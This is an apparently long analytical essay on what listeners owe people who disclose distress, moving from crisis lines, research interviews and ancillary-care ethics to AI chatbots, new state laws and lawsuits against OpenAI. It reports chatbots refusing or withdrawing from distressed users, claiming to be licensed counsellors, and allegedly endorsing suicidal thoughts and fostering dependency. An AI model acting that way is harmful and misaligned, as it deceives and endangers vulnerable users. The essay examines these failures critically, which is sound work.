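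Supporters of debriefing can object that its developers designed it for groups, often emergency workers, as part of a longer programme, whereas the review's conclusions are about single sessions with individuals. They can also cite a trial of 77 people, summarised in the Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Does brief psychological debriefing help manage psychological distress after trauma* (2006), in which people who had a session within 10 hours did better than those who waited more than 48. But everyone in that trial had a session, so it can't show that debriefing is better than nothing. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefits from offering several sessions but thought the evidence too uncertain to recommend such programmes for everyone exposed to trauma.

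Psychological first aid takes a more cautious approach. The WHO, the War Trauma Foundation and World Vision published a guide to it in 2011 for people who help after disasters, most of whom aren't therapists. Its three principles are look, listen and link. A helper at a flooded village would first check for danger and for people in urgent need. She would then approach a man sitting alone, ask what he needs, and listen if he wants to talk, without pressing him to say what happened or how he feels. She would then help him find his family, a dry place to sleep or a doctor. The guide also tells helpers not to make promises they can't keep, and to tell people when they are about to leave.

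Psychological first aid has much less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Tessa Dieltjens and colleagues (2014) searched for controlled studies and found none that could show whether it worked. The case for it rests mostly on the debriefing trials and on common sense, such as the fact that someone who has lost their house needs somewhere to sleep.

None of this means that asking people whether they are suicidal is dangerous. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State and asked a randomly chosen group of them about suicide. They found no sign that the questions increased distress or suicidal thoughts. A direct question about present danger takes a few seconds, and a helper can use the answer to decide what to do next, whereas debriefing asked for a full account of the past whether or not anyone had a use for it.

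### Crisis lines and peer supporters

Crisis-line volunteers hear from people who have chosen to call about their problems. Samaritans, which Chad Varah founded in London in 1953, relies on volunteers who listen without giving advice. New volunteers start with a mentor beside them, and at the end of a shift each volunteer talks through the calls with a shift leader. A caller normally gets whichever volunteer is free, which makes it harder to become attached to one of them.

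Crisis Text Line, an American service, gives its volunteers about 30 hours of training. Paid supervisors with mental health qualifications can watch the volunteers' conversations live and step in, so a volunteer who reads "I've taken the pills" doesn't have to decide alone what to do. This backup lets the service have volunteers with so little training talk to people in serious danger.

Services differ on what to do when a caller refuses help. Centres in the American 988 network first try to agree on a plan with the caller, but they send emergency services without consent if they think a life is in immediate danger and nothing else will work. Samaritans usually lets adult callers decide, with exceptions such as when a caller is no longer able to. Sending help without consent could save a caller who would later be glad of it, but it could also deter others from calling, like the therapy clients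 who hid suicidal thoughts for fear of being committed to hospital. No trial has compared the two policies, and one would be hard to run because the people a policy deters never call.

A kind manner does seem to help on crisis lines. Brian Mishara and colleagues (2007) listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. Callers tended to end the call in a better state when the helper showed empathy and respect, and when the two worked on the problem together. Some of this link could run the other way, since calm callers may be easier to be kind to. Active listening, such as restating what the caller had said, was not related to better results, much as empathic reflections have been found to do little for therapy clients. Mishara's team also found that helpers often failed to assess the risk of suicide, which shows that rules and training don't ensure that a service will notice serious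 danger.

Some centres phone callers back. In a 2018 study by Gould and colleagues, about 80% of the callers interviewed said that follow-up calls had helped to stop them killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people who disliked the calls may have declined the interview.

Peer supporters have had mental health problems or addictions themselves and use that experience to help others. Talking about themselves is part of the job, whereas a therapist does it only occasionally. A peer supporter might tell a man just out of hospital that she also spent her first week at home in bed, but she can't diagnose him or change his medication. In 2023 the US government's mental health agency recommended 40 to 60 hours of training for certification, plus 120 hours of supervised experience. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for peer support only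 if a qualified professional supervises it.

There is good evidence that people can benefit from helpers who don't provide treatment. Sonia Johnson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 441 people leaving the care of crisis teams in England to receive either a recovery workbook by post or the workbook and up to ten sessions with a peer support worker. Within a year, 29% of those offered the sessions had returned to acute care, compared with 38% of the others. The peer workers had supervision and a definite task, so the result is stronger evidence for supervised peer support than for help from sympathetic strangers.

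### Friendly interviewers

Social researchers who interview people at home have a different problem, because their research benefits when interviewees confide more. Janet Finch described this in *"It's Great to Have Someone to Talk to"* (1984). She had interviewed mothers who used playgroups and wives of clergymen, and was surprised by how readily they told her about their private lives. The clergymen's wives relaxed further when they learned she was also married to a clergyman.

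Finch attributed this to the women's circumstances rather than her skill. Many were isolated at home, were used to officials asking personal questions, and rarely had an interested visitor. She came away feeling that they "need to know how to protect themselves from people like me". Her main worry was for women as a group, because she could keep each woman's name secret and still publish findings that others might use against women in the same position.

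Jean Duncombe and Julie Jessop (2002) later asked whether it is ethical to fake friendship to collect data. Kara (2022) takes up their argument in *Is it ethical to be friends with research participants?* People are often friendly to get what they want, as when they apply for a loan, but both sides know why they are there. An interviewee, however, may have agreed to take part because she wanted company. Duncombe and Jessop found the problem worse in studies with repeated visits, where some participants began to treat them as friends but the researchers didn't reciprocate.

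Kara imagines a lonely, mostly housebound woman whose carers are too busy to chat. A researcher visits to evaluate her care, laughs at her jokes and mentions a few details of her own life. The woman tells her all sorts of things and hasn't felt so good in years. When the woman asks her to visit again, the researcher says she would like to but can't promise, which the woman correctly takes as a no. Kara thinks the researcher should have been honest and told the woman about a local befriending service.

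Kara also acknowledges that participants often call interviews "therapeutic" or "a treat". The woman in the example had a lovely afternoon, which she would not have had with a colder researcher. She was hurt by the suggestion of a friendship that the researcher did not intend to continue. The researcher could have been just as attentive and explained at the start that she would come only once.

### What someone owes after accepting private information

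In 2004, Leah Belsky and the philosopher Henry Richardson gave a more exact account of a listener's duties. They were writing about medical researchers who discover that a participant has a health problem unrelated to their study. Their position, which they called partial entrustment, falls between the view that researchers owe participants everything a personal doctor would and the view that, as scientists, they owe them no such care.

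In *Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations*, Richardson compares two cases involving a lawyer called Marvin. In the first, the man next to Marvin on a plane describes a lawsuit he plans to file. Marvin realises that the man will lose his claim unless he files within three days, but Marvin is tired, so he says nothing and goes to sleep. In the second, a potential client describes the same situation in Marvin's office. Marvin doesn't want the case, and again he doesn't mention the deadline. Richardson thinks Marvin has a special duty to warn the potential client but not the man on the plane.

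The difference is that in his office Marvin has agreed to receive private information as a lawyer. Applied to medical research, the argument goes like this:

1. Facts about a person's health are private, so a researcher needs permission to collect them.
2. By asking for permission, the researcher agrees to receive those facts.
3. Participants give up some privacy, and they usually understand the facts less well than the researcher does.
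4. The researcher therefore has a duty to respond competently to what she learns, but not to look after everything else in the participant's life.

Two tests set the limits of this duty. The first is scope, meaning whether the researchers needed permission to collect the information in order to do the study. *Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* gives the example of a malaria study, where a participant's dental problems would presumably fall outside the scope. A researcher can't shrink the scope by asking for too little permission, because it depends on the permission she needed.

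The second test is strength, which depends on how much the participant would benefit from care, how much they depend on the researchers to get it, how long and intense the relationship is, how much gratitude the researchers owe them, and how much the care would burden the study. Researchers who find worms in children in their study should give the children the cheap pills that cure the infection. At the other extreme, researchers in Benin found a dangerous ectopic pregnancy in a participant who needed surgery that the trial site couldn't provide. They paid for the surgery elsewhere, but Richardson doubts that they had to, because of the burden on the research.

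He also denies that researchers must look for extra problems. The duty partly makes up for a loss of privacy, and searching would reduce privacy further. By the same reasoning, an interviewer who hears about a violent husband should respond, but she has no duty to ask every woman about violence.

Critics think the scope test excludes too much. *Medical Researchers' Ancillary Care Obligations* instead bases the duty on the whole relationship between researcher and participant. A researcher walking a participant to a scanner might notice what looks like a melanoma on his neck. No study procedure revealed it, so on Richardson's account she has no special duty, although she may have the general duty to rescue that anyone has. Many people would find it odd that her duty depends on whether she saw the mark in the corridor or during an examination.

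Others object to the cost of ancillary care. In *‘Guidance should have been there 15 years ago’*, a study of research in Malawi, everyone interviewed supported researchers taking some responsibility for such care, but some opposed making it an obligation. A health official feared that funders couldn't sustain the higher standard. International guidance has still moved towards an obligation. According to *A chronological discourse analysis of ancillary care provision in guidance documents*, a 2021 document from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences was the first to clearly recognise one.

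Belsky and Richardson wrote about medical research, but their argument also fits Finch's interviews. A sociologist who asks about a woman's marriage has agreed to receive private information about it. The duty comes from that agreement, though the sociologist's friendliness can strengthen it by making the relationship more intense. The woman's isolation strengthens it too, because she may have nobody else to ask for help. For most interviewers, the duty would be something modest, such as finding the right service and checking that the woman has a safe way to contact it.

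### How the fields compare

| Setting | Who starts the disclosure | What the helper promises | What backup exists | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | The clinician, often with someone who hasn't complained | A useful result | Care staff and treatment services | Diagnosis, treatment and follow-up |
| Questions about partner violence | The clinician, after a warning sign (WHO) | Privacy and support | A written procedure, trained staff and referral | A safety plan and links to services |
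| Questions about social needs | The clinic | Often nothing explicit, though patients may expect help | Local services, where they exist | Referral if the patient wants it |
| Psychological first aid | The helper approaches, but the person chooses what to tell | Practical help, with no false promises | Relief and health services | A link to those services |
| Crisis line | The caller | Someone to listen now, and confidentiality within limits | A supervisor and, on some lines, emergency services | A response to immediate danger, and sometimes a call back |
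| Peer support | Either, often after the supporter's own story | Understanding from experience | A professional supervisor | Continued support, and referral when treatment is needed |
| Research interview | The researcher | Confidentiality, but no treatment | Often only a list of services | A competent response to what the questions reveal |

Screening has the most demanding rules because the clinician starts a conversation that the other person may have been content without. A crisis line can open with much less to offer because its callers have already decided to talk, and many have no one else to talk to at that hour. Good crisis lines still keep a supervisor on hand because volunteers can't control how serious the next call will be.

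Research interviews fit the principle worst. The researcher prompts the disclosure and benefits from it, and she may be alone in someone's living room with no supervisor to call. Finch's interviewees had agreed to answer questions, but they could hardly have known how much they would tell her.

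## Do these duties apply to an AI assistant and its maker?

A company that runs an AI assistant is in something like Finch's position. Its product is friendly, asks questions and hears more than people meant to tell, and the company benefits from the conversation. But a sociologist knows that she has come to ask about a marriage, whereas a conversation about suicide can begin with a request to format a spreadsheet. The argument for giving the company a listener's duties has four steps:

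1. Warm design invites people to confide.
2. Whoever invites a confidence owes the person a fitting response.
3. An AI assistant can't give one.
4. Its maker must therefore add the capacity to respond or stop inviting confidences.

The duty falls on the maker because an assistant can't be sued, fined or struck off, and it didn't choose its own manner.

### Testing the argument

An invitation doesn't have to change anyone's behaviour. A host who tells a guest to stay as long as he likes has invited him to stay, even if the guest already planned to. A defender of the argument can therefore accept that sympathy alone seems to draw out little extra disclosure, and still hold a company responsible for what its assistant asks and promises. A critic can reply that a kind tone is ordinary good manners, and that a pharmacist who is pleasant to customers isn't asking about their private lives. Both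 have a point, because an assistant that responds to news of a death by asking "What was he like?" invites the user to go on, while one that only says "I'm so sorry" does not.

The best defence of the duty to respond is Belsky and Richardson's argument that accepting private information brings a duty to deal with it competently. Their argument starts from a request for permission, though, and a user may type a secret that nobody asked for. Still, a company can't easily claim to be a bystander if it stores the conversation, lets the assistant remember it and uses it for training. What the company owes depends on what it offered, just as a friend who asks how you are owes you some attention but not treatment.

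The claim that assistants can't give a fitting response is too broad. They now usually recognise a plain statement of suicidal intent, and for someone who is lonely at midnight, an hour of decent conversation may be fitting enough. The claim is more accurate about follow-up, since an assistant can't phone the next day, but that limit comes from how companies run their products. In the Therabot trial, staff read the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so a company can add human follow-up if it pays for it.

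The conclusion also has a gap. If people confide mainly because nobody is judging them, a company that stops inviting confidences will still receive them, so it would still need an assistant that recognises danger and answers safely. A company could also tell people beforehand what its assistant can't do, as therapists explain the limits of confidentiality. That would make the invitation more honest, but it wouldn't help someone already in danger.

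### Judging a chatbot by a therapist's code

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when practitioners held chatbots to professional codes. Seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy spent 18 months writing instructions that told models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to act as counsellors. They tested the instructions on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss the results. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers made these by giving a model transcripts of real counselling, each cut off after one of the client's messages, and having it write the next reply.

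The researchers sorted the problems into 15 violations under five headings: ignoring the client's context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and safety failures. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The model called this a very significant pain and a heavy burden. All three psychologists thought this response had reinforced a belief the model should have helped her question.

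The researchers use the term "deceptive empathy" for phrases such as "I understand" or "I see you" when they come from a system that has no self that could understand. One model told a client whose mother had died, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." The practitioners worried that such language would make people see the chatbot as a true companion and become dependent on it. They called these strategies unethical design features.

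But the practitioners also objected when models were cold. When a client said that days like this made them feel lonely, a model replied that it couldn't help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. The client had already described being rejected, and one psychologist thought the model had rejected them again. The psychologist wanted it to give a crisis line number and explain the limits of its training, "with empathy and compassion".

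These demands conflict if every sympathetic phrase from a machine is a deception. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, says that models' limited small talk and self-disclosure lowered their ratings for interpersonal skill in many sessions, but that a model couldn't truthfully say even "I'm sorry that happened".

That seems too strict. A receptionist who says she is sorry to hear about your accident may feel very little, and you know it. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed valued a chatbot's empathy without believing it cared. An assistant could also sound kind without making claims about itself. It could say "That sounds like a lonely day", which is about the user and can be true, instead of "I can wholeheartedly empathize", which a model wrote to the bereaved client.

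Iftikhar and colleagues identified kinds of breach but did not measure how often they occur. The models are old, the sessions came from one support platform, and all three psychologists worked in the same country. The simulated clients also couldn't react to what the model wrote.

The codes were a fair test because the models studied had instructions to act as counsellors. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (2024) also applies standards of competence, consent and confidentiality to models that provide mental health services. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) builds test scenarios from Chinese national rules, including a 2025 trial ethics code, and checks whether models can tell counselling from diagnosis and treatment. A general assistant helping someone plan a holiday hasn't taken on a counsellor's role in the same way.

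### Mistaking a chatbot for treatment

But the user may think it has. In medical research, a trial participant has a therapeutic misconception when she believes the doctors chose her treatment to suit her. The trial's purpose is to produce knowledge, and her drug may have been chosen at random. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) applies the idea to people who overestimate how much therapeutic help a chatbot can give and underestimate its limits.

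They illustrate it with an invented patient, Jane, who travels about two hours a week to see her therapist and then loses her job. The therapist suggests meeting less often and using a chatbot, for $10 a month, to track her moods and offer exercises between sessions. Jane tells it more intimate things than she ever told the therapist. When she later mentions suicidal thoughts, it offers exercises and helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, who phones her. Jane is disappointed because she had expected the chatbot to care for her as the therapist did.

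This chatbot did more than most assistants can, since it recognised the danger and got a human to follow up. Jane's therapist had also told her what the chatbot was for. If Jane's case is realistic, explaining an assistant's role once won't always correct a user's misunderstanding of it, though an invented case can't show how common that is.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon trace the misconception to four sources: marketing, a felt alliance with the chatbot, biased design, and a false sense of managing one's own care. Woebot, a mental health app that has since closed, stated on its website that it should "not replace clinical care", but also presented itself as an answer to waiting lists. It told users things like "I'm really proud of you", and some came to feel that it was a real person who showed concern, even though it reminded them that it wasn't. On Character.AI, Iftikhar and colleagues found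 a character called Therapist that had held more than 40 million conversations. It claimed to be a licensed counsellor, above a small disclaimer telling users to treat everything it said as fiction.

Even if warmth doesn't make people disclose more, it could therefore cause a problem by leading them to expect a therapist's confidentiality or follow-up. Many users already overestimate their legal privacy, but researchers haven't established how much of this comes from an assistant's manner. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls for studies of how illusions of understanding and neutrality affect users, and of whether teenagers and people in acute distress are more susceptible.

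### Four standards for the same message

Suppose a man asks a general-purpose AI assistant to tidy up his CV and adds, "Not that it matters, most nights I think about killing myself." How the assistant should respond depends on which existing standard we apply.

| Standard | What the reply should do | What the company should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Assess the danger in detail and agree on a safety plan | A qualified person who takes responsibility, keeps records, follows up and can alert others if his life is at risk |
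| Trained lay helper | Put the CV aside, ask directly whether he is in danger now, listen, and help him contact a crisis line | A supervisor who can take over |
| Maker of a consumer product | Avoid harm that the maker could foresee and reasonably prevent | Testing, warnings, honest advertising, and repairs when faults appear |
| Tool used at an adult's discretion | Edit the CV, and answer honestly if he asks for help | Privacy, with no monitoring and no alerts |

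The clinician's standard would protect him best if a company could meet it, but he didn't ask for a therapist and the company didn't offer one. If the law held every assistant to this standard, many companies would probably program theirs to refuse such conversations, which the psychologists in Iftikhar's study condemned as abandonment. The standard suits products sold as treatment.

At the other extreme, a word processor does nothing when someone types a suicide note, and few people think it should. Treating an assistant the same way would protect a man who confides in it because it can't send the police to his door. But an assistant, unlike a word processor, has to write something back, and he would take a reply that discusses only his CV to mean that his remark wasn't worth answering. This standard also assumes that the user is a capable adult, so it offers little to a teenager or to someone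 too distressed to ask for help.

The product standard covers faults that don't show in a single reply, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. In California, a product's design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test includes whether a safer design was feasible. Both tests apply to the design in general, so a product could pass even though it failed this man.

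The lay helper's standard seems the most reasonable one for the reply itself. It doesn't require a diagnosis, and assistants can already meet most of it, but they lack the supervisor. If a trained person spent ten minutes a week on each of the roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning, that would take 250,000 hours a week, or about 6,250 people working 40 hours each. Many conversations would need far longer than ten minutes. A very large company could perhaps afford this, but a small one couldn't. Users would also have to accept that a stranger might join the conversation.

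### Is an assistant more like a friend?

Critics of these duties can object that the man with the CV brought up suicide himself. Nobody thinks a hairdresser takes on a counsellor's duties because a customer tells her about his divorce, even if she has been warm to him for years. Holding a listener responsible for confidences she didn't seek would give her a reason to be less warm.

Many users also have no better option. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, who criticize these products, acknowledge that chatbots can reach people who live far from a clinic, can't afford one or are ashamed to go. Someone like Jane who had no therapist would lose the most if companies responded to new duties by making their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide.

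Privacy without judgment is valuable in itself. A person may want to say something terrible once, to see how it looks in words, without anyone acting on it. Every safeguard that involves a supervisor or an emergency contact takes away some of that freedom. Human friends also do much of the world's listening without training or a written procedure, and nobody proposes to license them even though they sometimes say the wrong thing.

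Scale is the usual reason given for expecting more of a company than of a friend, and it is a good reason to require testing before release. A friend's mistake affects one person, and other people's friends make different mistakes, but a fault in a popular model can affect everyone in the same situation on the same day. However, scale multiplies good replies too, and it doesn't explain why the company owes any particular user more than a friend would, since a crisis line doesn't owe a caller more because it is busy.

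Another difference is that a company, unlike a friend, may profit from keeping you talking if you become too attached to cancel. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof that an assistant harms people, since therapists also charge for their time. With a flat monthly fee, long conversations can even cost a company money.

The most convincing argument that these duties apply to the maker is that it chooses the assistant's manner. A friend's warmth is part of her character, but a company decides whether its assistant will claim to have missed someone, and it can test the effects on thousands of people first. It should be responsible for the effects it could foresee. But a cold manner is also a choice, and it might make someone stop typing, so the company's responsibility doesn't settle which manner it should choose.

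Together, these answers justify asking more of a company than of a friend, although none of them makes the company a therapist. In particular, they justify asking it to test its assistant, describe it honestly and not encourage more trust than is warranted.

### What the law requires

Iftikhar and colleagues point out that chatbots don't fit existing systems of professional regulation. Lawmakers have started to fill the gap, but they have quite different ideas of what an assistant is.

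Illinois treats the problem as unlicensed therapy. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (House Bill 1806) took effect in August 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They must review any treatment plan AI produces. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

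This is close to the clinician's standard, and it seems well aimed at products like Character.AI's Therapist. It applies much less to the man and his CV. A company that never presents its general assistant as therapy can probably let it keep discussing depression, so the law could change how companies describe their assistants more than what users tell those assistants.

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. It defines a companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The mention of questions fits the experimental evidence on disclosure. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation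 that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the law doesn't cover its product.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could well include a general assistant with memory. Operators can't run such a system without a published procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the system must by default suggest a break every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

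From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Neither California nor New York requires a company to find out whether the people it referred reached anyone, so both laws require less than a warm referral.

China's internet regulator proposed a stronger duty in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. A human would have to take over the conversation when a user explicitly said they were going to harm or kill themselves, and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also bar companies from designing services to make users emotionally dependent or replace their social contact. The takeover rule would supply the supervisor that assistants lack, but it would also give people a strong reason to keep quiet about such plans, much as the threat of hospitalization does in therapy.

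### What families allege against OpenAI

Lawsuits apply older legal rules to the same problem. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family must prove a lack of reasonable care for the negligence claim, but not for strict liability, which covers defective products.

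The Raines allege that their son began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an assistant can keep recommending a helpline and still respond badly to whatever the user says next.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Coordination means the cases raise common questions and is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)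 describes eight of the cases from the plaintiffs' motion, which it warns is partisan. Five involve deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors. The courts will therefore have to consider how far an adult's own choice to use ChatGPT limits OpenAI's responsibility.

By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes one by Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. Habib says ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He objects to the ideas in the conversations at least as much as their tone, so a less affectionate ChatGPT might not have prevented what he describes.

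Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on another family's lawsuit, in which the parents of a woman who died accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. A court that accepted this reasoning would be judging ChatGPT by what it did rather than by how OpenAI described it.

In a similar case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused her son's death.

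### What the states allege

Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that British Columbia sued in September, and Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) reports a Texas suit later in October.

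According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users and fostered dependency. Arizona comes closest to the argument about invited confidences. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

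OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. It says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Even if those figures are accurate, they may reveal little about the few who confide in it for hours. AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the protections for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

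These are still allegations. The states could win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without showing that a warm manner led anyone to confide. The families have to prove more, because they must connect ChatGPT's design to a particular person's injury or death. At the start of December 2026, the families were still in court over whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

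## Which designs keep support while limiting the harm?

While the courts decide what OpenAI owed these families, companies have to choose how their assistants talk to people in distress. Making an assistant cold, or having it refuse such conversations, is an easy precaution that people in distress can take as a rejection.

### What coldness costs

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 Americans who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the respondents. One woman felt shame when an assistant refused to discuss a subject. A man who saw ChatGPT as a friend said he felt he was losing a friend. When another man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised and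 began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it.

The professionals mostly wanted assistants to refer people to human help, but they saw the same danger. One thought a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said an assistant that gave only a crisis number could seem to be hanging up.

These accounts probably make refusals look worse than they usually are. Tang and colleagues also asked users and professionals to rate example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave them 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, close to the midpoint, even though most of the examples came from complaints in the press and on Reddit. Both groups expected refusals to do more good in the long term than at the time. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him elsewhere, though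 he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre.

An assistant can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing anything. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* describes a study in which 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed one suicide risk after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. The model nearly always expressed sympathy and nearly always encouraged the client to reach out to someone. But only 14% of its 829 replies invited the client to keep talking, and it was about one-sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. The study tested only one model, and the clients were role-played. Still, a company that checked only for sympathy and a referral would have passed most of these replies.

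A cool manner seems to do less harm in ordinary conversation, since people in Kirk's trial came to like the colder models more over the month. Harm is more likely if an assistant that has been friendly for weeks turns formal when someone mentions suicide.

### A kind tone that follows the user

An assistant that is kind without claiming feelings or friendship should give people the comfort of a sympathetic reply without suggesting a bond it can't maintain. No trial has compared such an assistant with a relationship-seeking one over several weeks, so the effect on reliance is unknown.

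It is at least feasible to design a chatbot that is warm but clear that it is a support rather than a friend. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, played depressed clients with four popular therapy chatbots built on ChatGPT and asked questions such as "Are you my friend?" The chatbots scored between 0.75 and 1 on a section that rewarded both warm language and a clear role. They scored lower on monitoring and risk, at 0.67 to 0.75.

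If designers drop the human touches, some people will like the assistant less or tell it less. Young adolescents mostly preferred the chatbot that promised loyalty, and adults wrote more to a chatbot called Sam than to an identical one called D12. But according to Dolan, the researchers who ran the Sam experiment warned that even subtle deception can damage trust.

A related rule is to follow what the user raises and not probe for more. If a man says he is dreading his father's funeral, the assistant can ask about the funeral but has no reason to ask about his childhood. Questions draw out more disclosure than sympathy does, so this rule should reduce how often an assistant invites confidences it can't handle. It also suits what many people want. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults about using AI in a mental health crisis and found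 that 44% had used it to vent.

The rule needs an exception for present danger, because someone who hints at suicide may never say it openly unless asked. It also works badly for people whose illness makes them seek reassurance. The leader of a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder told Ajmani's team that repeated reassurance can feed the compulsion, and that "it's OK to not know" might be a more helpful answer. No trial seems to have compared following with probing in an AI assistant, so the case for the rule rests on the disclosure experiments and the poor record of debriefing.

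### Saying what the assistant is and can't do

People would be less shocked by a refusal if they knew the assistant's limits beforehand. Both groups in Tang's study wanted assistants to explain these limits early. One professional compared this to her duty to tell patients when she would have to break confidentiality. Another suggested listing signs that the assistant has begun to do harm, like the side effects on a medicine label.

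This is evidence of what people say they want, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether an explanation makes a later refusal less upsetting. A notice at the start also suits a general assistant poorly, because few people who want help with a spreadsheet will read about suicide. An assistant could instead wait until the conversation turns personal and then briefly say that it can't check on the person later. Some people would then stop confiding in it, just as some therapy clients hold back once they know the limits of confidentiality.

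Reminders that the user is talking to a machine are a weaker measure, though New York and California require them of some services. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people who know a chatbot is a machine still become attached to it. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so a reminder could encourage them. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone.

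Their opinion paper doesn't show that reminders cause these harms. UX Magazine reports an experiment by Santiago Castiello and colleagues that supports part of the argument. The researchers told all participants beforehand that they would be talking to a program with no mental life, and participants still warmed to it, especially when its personality resembled their own. But the experiment had no comparison group that wasn't told this, so the warning may still have reduced attachment somewhat. Reminders may be more useful to someone who has started to believe that a character is a real person than to someone who is merely fond of it.

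### Getting people to human help

A list of phone numbers does little for many people in a crisis. None of Ajmani's 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after talking to the AI, even when it kept suggesting one. One person found the repeated advice so frustrating that they gave up and went to sleep. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports that in another small sample, 49 of 74 people said they would avoid crisis lines because the lines wouldn't help.

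Yet 60% of Ajmani's respondents took a useful step afterwards: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity, and most respondents liked the AI, so these shares are probably higher than usual. But they suggest that a helpline shouldn't be the only place an assistant sends people. Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed an expert who proposed asking people whether they had somewhere or someone to turn to the next day.

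Two randomised trials tested a modest improvement on the list of numbers: asking people why they wouldn't call and answering their worry. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports the first, which took place on Koko, an app where users help one another with stressful thoughts. Software, with human moderators for uncertain cases, identified 1,580 users as possibly in crisis. All of them saw a list of services, and about half could also pick a worry from a menu and read a short answer. Someone who feared that the police would come, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

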